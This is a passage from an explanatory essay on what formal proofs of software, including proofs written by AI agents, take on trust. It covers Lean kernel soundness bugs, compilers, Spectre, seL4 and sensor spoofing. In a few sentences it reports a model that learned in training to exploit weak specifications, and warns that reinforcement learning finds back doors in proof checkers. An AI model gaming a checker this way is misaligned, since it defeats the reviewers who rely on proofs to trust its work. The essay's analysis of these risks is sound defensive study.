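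The usual reply is that people can review the specification, because it is much shorter than the code. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026) describes a prototype, built with Microsoft Research, that uses this idea. A team agrees on what the software should do, an agent writes the program and a proof, and Verus checks the proof. Tests cover whatever the agent can't prove. People no longer have to read every line, so they can spend more time on the plan. GitHub Next's diagram of the time saved is only illustrative, so nobody yet knows how much reviewing this avoids.

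One specification can sometimes serve many programs. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes how AI agents translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq into Lean and proved each translation equivalent to the original. A program generated the equivalence requirement from each source statement, so people had to review only the general definition. The agents completed 97 per cent of the translations unaided, and people spent about 15 hours solving six that blocked the rest.

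Under the simplest suitable notion of equivalence, however, any two true statements are equivalent, so the single word "True" would count as a translation of "my C++ compiler is correct". Theorem therefore also required the parts of the two statements to correspond. If the reviewers had missed this loophole, it would have affected every statement in the book. The method also needs an original to translate, and a faithful translation of the leaking handler would leak too.

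A short specification can still take a long time to get right. Tan cites a project to formalise a result in advanced mathematics, where experts needed a month just to translate the key theorem's statement into Lean. Not all specifications are short, either. Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) note in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* that verifiers like VeriFast need many complex auxiliary specifications to describe how a program's data is linked in memory. The verifier can catch mistakes in many of these, but people have to understand any definitions that appear in the final guarantee.

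An engineer at the software company Tweag (2026) tried writing only specifications and having a model write all the code. The engineer found the model's proofs very promising but wasn't convinced that this was a good or efficient way to program. This was one small experiment, and a pump manufacturer might accept some inefficiency to get a proof.

The reply to Andronick and Klein seems right about errors in what the specification states, because a reader can examine a few lines more carefully than a few thousand. It is less convincing about omissions, since a missing requirement is as easy to overlook in a short specification as the missing comparison was in `handle`. Reviewers need a separate list to check the specification against, such as the safety requirements and hazards that certification standards already require manufacturers to record. If the list for `handle` included "never reveal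 data from earlier messages", a reviewer would see that the memory-safety specification has no matching line.

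## What a proof takes on trust

Suppose a reviewer adds that missing line to the specification, and a model proves that `handle` and its caller never reveal data from earlier messages. A pump running this code could still reveal some, because the proof depends on a trusted base that it doesn't verify. This base includes the proof checker, the mathematical description of C or of the processor, the compiler, the unproved parts of the program, the operating system, the hardware, and the physical world that the pump's sensors measure. If any of these is wrong, the theorem may not hold for the pump, even if it is true of the mathematical description.

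### The proof checker

A soundness bug lets a proof checker accept a proof of a false statement. A producer can then use that statement to prove anything, as with Dafny's `assume false`, including that the original `handle` never reads outside the record.

In December 2025 Kleppmann thought it virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past a checker. The following summer, researchers using AI models found several ways to do it in Lean. The release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026), Lean 4.32.2 and Lean 4.33.1 describe five of the bugs:

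| Fixed | Fault in the official kernel | Found by | What still rejected the false proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | It accepted some definitions that contained stray variables | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Checking the finished proof in a separate process |
| 28 July | It didn't check the types of some arguments that a definition never used | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | An up-to-date copy of nanoda, a kernel written in Rust |
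| 21 August | Whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on earlier comparisons | OpenAI's internal models | nanoda |
| 21 August | It skipped a safeguard for certain malformed expressions | OpenAI's internal models | Probably lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean; nanoda had the same fault |
| 21 August | A 32-bit counter could wrap round and corrupt the kernel's memory | OpenAI's internal models | Any kernel that doesn't use Lean's runtime |

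Kumar used the second bug to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture, which is that you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd. His proof passed the official kernel and also a week-old copy of nanoda. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' explanation that the two kernels had unrelated bugs. The official kernel never inspected one expression in the proof. The old nanoda inspected it but didn't check a name inside it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had read the report of nanoda's bug.

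Two independent kernels would very rarely both accept the same faulty proof by accident. But an attacker doesn't choose proofs at random, and needs only one that triggers a bug in each kernel. Multiplying the kernels' error rates therefore doesn't measure how well they resist an attack.

Kernels are also not always independent of each other. According to Lean Kernel Arena's page on lean4lean, that kernel derives directly from the official one and probably shares some of its bugs. It failed 7 of 277 shared tests, and the July bug affected it too. Lean Kernel Arena runs the same tests on many other kernels, including ones written in Haskell, C# and the typesetting language TeX.

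An honest author is unlikely to trigger any of the bugs in the table, because they all need deliberately constructed input. But a recipient who demands proofs because the producer may be hostile still has to worry about them. A model might also find such a bug even if its developers mean no harm. In *Why Lean?*, de Moura (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that reinforcement learning is very good at finding back doors in proof assistants. Tan's model learned in training to exploit weak specifications, and another model could learn to exploit a soundness bug in the same way.

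Trusting the kernel means trusting more than its own few thousand lines of code. Lean's kernel uses an outside library, GMP, for large numbers, and bugs in old versions of GMP could make the kernel accept false results. The counter that wrapped round was in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory for every Lean program. Rocq has a similar weakness. A contributor to the forum thread *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* (Coq is Rocq's old name) says that a user can corrupt Rocq's memory, after which nothing it accepts is reliable. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have also had soundness bugs.

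A recipient should check untrusted proofs in a separate process, using current versions of at least two independently written kernels. Lean's developers fixed Kumar's bug within an hour of the report, and they now have the kernel check more of what it generates internally. More such bugs may well turn up. *Lean4Lean* (2024) observes that soundness bugs are rare but usually occur where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong, so ordinary tests tend to miss them.

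### The model of the program and its surroundings

A theorem about `handle` concerns a mathematical model of C or of a processor. If the real thing behaves differently, the theorem doesn't apply.

Lean has had this problem. Some of its functions have a logical definition, which proofs use, and a faster compiled version, which programs run. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploited a fault in one such function, which extracts part of a string, to make Lean display a very short "proof" of the theorem, whose real proof is famously long. The kernel wasn't at fault. Lean's September 2026 release fixed a memory error in this function and a mismatch between its logical definition and its compiled version.

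Another common source of error is how computers represent numbers. Some programs protect personal data by adding random noise to published statistics, and the usual proofs assume that the noise can be any real number. But computers round numbers, so some outputs can arise from only one of the possible true answers, and an attacker who sees such an output learns the true answer. A talk published by Lean cites Mironov's attack, which broke the protection in this way. SampCert, a verified library that Amazon uses, instead draws noise from whole numbers, which a computer can represent exactly.

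The best-known example from network security is KRACK, a flaw in Wi-Fi's WPA2 protection that Vanhoef and Piessens published in 2017. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a key. Researchers had proved in 2005 that the key stays secret and that each side knows who the other is, and both properties still held during the attack.

The proof had left out the step in which the device installs the key and starts using it. The third message tells the device to do this, and the access point sends that message again if it gets no answer. An attacker could block the answer, so that the device received the message twice. Many devices then installed the same key a second time and reset the counter that makes each packet's encryption different. The device therefore encrypted two packets, `m1` and `m2`, with the same stream of bits, `k`. Combining the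 encrypted packets removes `k`:

```
(m1 xor k) xor (m2 xor k) = m1 xor m2
```

An attacker who knows or can guess `m1` then learns `m2` without learning the key. In 2020, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger published a more detailed model of WPA2 that includes installing keys, and proved that the corrected protocol resists these attacks. Engineers can test a model of a processor by running the same instructions on the model and on a real chip and comparing the results, although this covers only a sample of the possible instructions.

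### The compiler and linker

A proof about C code assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly and that the linker combines the right compiled pieces into one program. The C compiler CompCert removes most of the first assumption because it comes with a proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* with a tool called Csmith. It writes random C programs with only one correct result, compiles each with several compilers, and runs the compiled versions. If the results differ, at least one compiler has a bug. The tests led to 79 bug reports for GCC and 202 for Clang, according to a blog post by Keles. These totals aren't a fair comparison with CompCert, because GCC and Clang are much larger compilers that optimise code more aggressively. The location of the bugs is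 better evidence, because all the other compilers had bugs in the middle stages, which optimise the program, while Csmith found none in CompCert's proved middle stages. The researchers also tested a later version of CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no program that it compiled wrongly.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports bugs in CompCert's front end, which had no proof at the time. It also reports a mistake in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which the proof took on trust. The model didn't limit a certain number in an instruction to 16 bits, so CompCert could produce an instruction that doesn't exist. The assembler, which turns instructions into binary code and was also unproved, rejected it.

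CompCert's theorem applies only to source code whose behaviour the C standard defines, so it does not cover the original `handle`, which reads past the end of the record.

Engineers can also check the compiler's output instead of proving the compiler correct. The seL4 team did this by proving that the kernel's binary matched its C code, so they no longer had to trust the compiler or the linker. Anthropic and Google DeepMind proved properties of compiled code directly, but they had to trust their models of the processor and of Linux.

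### Unproved code around the proved part

A compression library called lean-zip was one of the first substantial programs that AI agents both wrote and verified. De Moura reports that a general-purpose model with no special training in theorem proving converted zlib, a widely used C library, to Lean. The new version passed zlib's test suite, and the model then proved this theorem, slightly simplified here:

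```
for every compression level and all data of less than 1 GB:
    decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
```

The theorem guarantees that users can get back whatever they compress. It doesn't cover decompressing a file from another source, which is how an attacker would reach the library. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it, though they would have failed zlib's tests.

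kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, had a Claude agent attack lean-zip. The proofs and documentation had first been stripped out, so that the agent wouldn't give up on learning that the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105.8 million runs, and wrote 48 malicious files by hand. It found two bugs, neither of them in the proved code.

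One was in the code that opens ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. A ZIP file records how much compressed data it contains, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the number against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes crashed the program. The original `handle` had the same mistake.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime and affected every Lean program that reads data into an array of bytes. To make room for `n` bytes, the runtime requested `24 + n`. On a 64-bit machine, if `n` is the largest possible number, the sum wraps round:

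```
24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the machine stores as 23
```

The runtime then reserved 23 bytes but allowed a read of up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them. A small ZIP file could also trigger this bug through the same unchecked length, so one comparison in the archive code would have protected lean-zip from both bugs. The runtime also had to be fixed, because other programs could trigger its bug in other ways.

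kirancodes calls the absence of memory errors in the application code remarkable. But this is weak evidence for the value of the theorem, because Lean checks array bounds and manages memory automatically, so unproved Lean code would also have few such errors. Claude's own assessment gave most of the credit to Lean's type system. Fuzzing for crashes and memory errors also doesn't test for wrong output, which is what the theorem excludes.

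Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, provide stronger evidence. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results:

| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
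| Unproved code between the verified part and the network, disk or clients | 11 | In Verdi, a client could hide extra commands inside a stored value |
| The specification | 3 | IronFleet's didn't require the system to carry out each request only once |
| The verification tools | 2 | If the solver crashed, IronFleet's build tool could report that the proof had passed |

The researchers spent more than eight months on the study. They looked specifically for mistakes in the systems' verified protocols and found none, although ordinary systems of this kind often have them.

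The best way to shrink this layer is to prove more of the program. If that isn't possible, engineers can keep the unproved part small and test it thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests the boundary between proved and unproved code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

Customers also need to know where that boundary is, and they can't learn it from a label such as "verified". Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, which sells high-assurance cryptography. Symbolic Software, a critic of the company, says Cryspen responded by blocking its GitHub account, closing its proposed fixes and accusing it of bad faith. Cryspen also published a reply about the strengths and limits of formal verification. The bugs alone don't show that any proof was wrong, since a library can combine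 proved and unproved code.

### The operating system

Most programs rely on an operating system to store files, deliver messages and keep other programs out of their memory. For about twenty years, the developers of PostgreSQL, a widely used database, assumed that if a write to disk failed, the database could safely try again. In 2018 they learned that Linux might report the failure once, discard the data, and then report success on the second attempt. A proof of the database that relied on the same assumption would have been valid but would not have prevented the data loss.

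The kernel seL4 replaces much of this trust with proof. It shows that the C code does what the kernel's specification says and that programs can't get round the kernel's access controls. Its developers publish what they still assume:

- The hardware works as described, and nobody has tampered with it.
- A few hundred lines of assembly code are correct.
- The code that starts the kernel is correct.
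- The kernel manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are either trustworthy or unable to reach the kernel's memory.

The main proofs also do not cover information leaks through timing. This list is unusually clear, and other vendors of verified software should publish one like it.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 and related methods in its HACMS programme from 2012 to 2017. Professional attackers took over the original version of a small quadcopter. Engineers then rebuilt its software using seL4 and languages that prevent memory errors. The attackers had the source code and six weeks to break into the new version, but failed.

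A later trial used Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. This time the attackers started with complete control of the Linux system that ran its camera. They could crash that system, but they couldn't escape from it or interfere with the flight controls. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), who managed the programme, describe both trials in *The HACMS program*.

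The Little Bird result is more useful to a pump manufacturer because the Little Bird engineers didn't have to verify everything. Verified separation kept a compromised camera away from the flight controls, and it could keep a pump's network software away from the code that drives its motor. The quadcopter trial is weaker evidence for proof in particular, since the engineers also changed the language and the design. Both trials show only that one skilled team failed within its time limit, not that an attack is impossible.

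### Timing and speculative execution

A Hoare triple describes a program's values at the start and at the end, and there is no clock in it. Suppose the pump accepts a message only if it carries a 16-byte tag that nobody can compute without a secret key. This function compares the tag that arrived with the correct one:

```c
int same_tag(const uint8_t *a, const uint8_t *b)
{
    for (size_t i = 0; i < 16; i++) {
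        if (a[i] != b[i]) { return 0; }
    }
    return 1;
}
```

The natural postcondition is that the function returns 1 exactly when all 16 bytes match. This is easy to prove, but the function is still insecure because it takes slightly longer when the first byte is right. An attacker can try all 256 values for the first byte, keep the one that takes longest, and repeat this for each remaining byte. This takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts, not counting the repetitions needed to average out noise, instead of up to 2¹²⁸. In 2007 hobbyists used this method to forge a 16-byte code that Microsoft's Xbox 360 checked when it started.

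The remedy is to compare all 16 bytes every time. The slower function satisfies the same postcondition, so proving that postcondition doesn't distinguish the safe version from the unsafe one. To distinguish them, the machine model must also record whatever affects timing, usually every branch the program takes and every memory address it uses. The specification then requires that two runs which differ only in their secrets produce the same record.

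A proof that source code does not leak secrets through timing can fail to hold after compilation. In 2024 the researcher Antoon Purnal found that the Clang compiler had turned branch-free code in the reference implementation of Kyber, an encryption algorithm designed to resist quantum computers, into code that branched on a secret bit. An attacker could use the timing differences to recover the key, so it is better to prove timing properties of the compiled code.

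Speculative execution causes a harder problem. To save time, many processors guess which way a branch will go and start on the instructions that follow before they know. In the repaired `handle`, the important branch is this one:

```c
if (n > rec_len - 3) { return 0; }        /* stated length too large */
```

If recent messages were all well formed, the processor may predict that the next one will pass too, and start reading bytes beyond the record. If the prediction is wrong, the processor cancels the results, so `handle` returns 0, as proved. But the cancelled instructions may have changed which data is in the cache, a small, fast memory. If one of them used a secret byte to choose an address, as in a table lookup, an attacker can learn the byte by finding which address is now fast to read. `handle` only copies bytes, but code that decodes a payload often contains such lookups.

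Researchers published this attack in January 2018 under the name Spectre. The usual proof that every read is inside the record remains valid, because in its model the cancelled instructions never ran. Meltdown, an attack made public at the same time, let ordinary programs read the operating system's memory on many processors. seL4's developers had to add a defence for affected chips, although no theorem about the kernel had turned out to be false.

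Some newer models include instructions that the processor runs after a wrong guess. Chip makers don't publish every detail of how their processors guess, so people who build these models must either assume the worst or risk missing something. Programmers can also add an instruction that makes the processor wait for the comparison. Many small controllers barely guess ahead, which makes them slower but much easier to reason about.

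### Faulty hardware and the physical world

Processors have ordinary bugs too. Intel's Pentium gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions because the company had left five entries out of a table. Replacing the chips cost Intel 475 million dollars in 1994, and it later began to verify its arithmetic circuits formally. A correct design can still fail in use. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip could flip bits in neighbouring rows, even if the program doing the reading had no permission to change them. Error-correcting memory fixes many such flips. Car makers often run the same program on two processor cores and compare the results, which catches random faults but not a design error that both cores share.

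Beyond the hardware, a proof about a controller takes its sensor readings as given. Researchers in South Korea showed in 2015 that they could crash a drone by playing a sound that made its gyroscope vibrate. The flight software could have been correct, since it was responding properly to false readings. Similarly, a proof that a pump turns its motor the right number of times doesn't show that the patient gets the drug, because the tube may be kinked. A second sensor that works on a different principle, such as one that measures the flow in the tube, will help here, but more proof about the software won't.

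### Do these bugs count against formal verification?

Sceptics argue that companies would do better to spend their money on testing, because verified software keeps turning out to have bugs. Antithesis tested implementations of Raft, a popular method for keeping copies of data consistent, and its *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reports bugs in all of them. The bugs violated Raft's most important safety property, and the company found them despite what it calls "the investment in formal methods".

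Raft has a formal specification, but programmers normally use it as a guide and write their implementations by hand, without proving that the code matches it. They may mistranslate the specification, or have to decide something it leaves open, such as what data a computer keeps after a crash. Antithesis's results are therefore good evidence that a verified design doesn't protect unverified code, but not that proofs about code are unreliable. The company also reported flaws in its own verified software, which might have been evidence of that, but it didn't say whether the flaws were in the proved part.

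Automated tests can connect a design to its code with less work than a full proof. *Smart Casual Verification of CCF’s Distributed Consensus and Consistency Protocols* (2024) describes how engineers used them to check an existing C++ system against a formal specification whenever somebody changed the code. This work exposed subtle bugs in both the design and the code before they could affect users. Such tests show only that the tested runs match the specification, but they would catch many of the mistakes a handwritten Raft implementation is likely to contain.

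If a theorem about a program is correct and all its assumptions hold, the program can't violate it, so any violation must come from something outside the proof. When defenders of verification reply that bugs in verified systems cluster outside the proved part, their claim is therefore partly true by definition. Since no bug could refute it, it is little evidence of how safe verified software is. In practice, safety depends on how much lies outside the proof and how bad the bugs there are.

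Long, expert searches of CompCert and the three distributed systems found no mistakes in the proved algorithms, though comparable unverified software often has them. The remaining bugs were few, but some were serious, and most were in small pieces of unproved code or in false assumptions about what surrounded the proof. The studies don't show that verified systems are safe overall. They also don't show that proof is better value than testing, because nobody has given two similar teams the same budget and compared the results. Specialists built these systems, mostly as research projects, so the results may not apply to programs that agents write and prove with little supervision.

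Sceptics and defenders should be able to agree that testing should focus on the proof's assumptions. Running a fuzzer overnight on the proved loop in `handle` is mostly a waste of time, but using it to send malformed messages through the real network driver, on the real controller, tests assumptions the proof depends on. A manufacturer could attach a test, a run-time check or a second sensor to each assumption on its list, starting with the claim that `rec_len` is the number of bytes that arrived.
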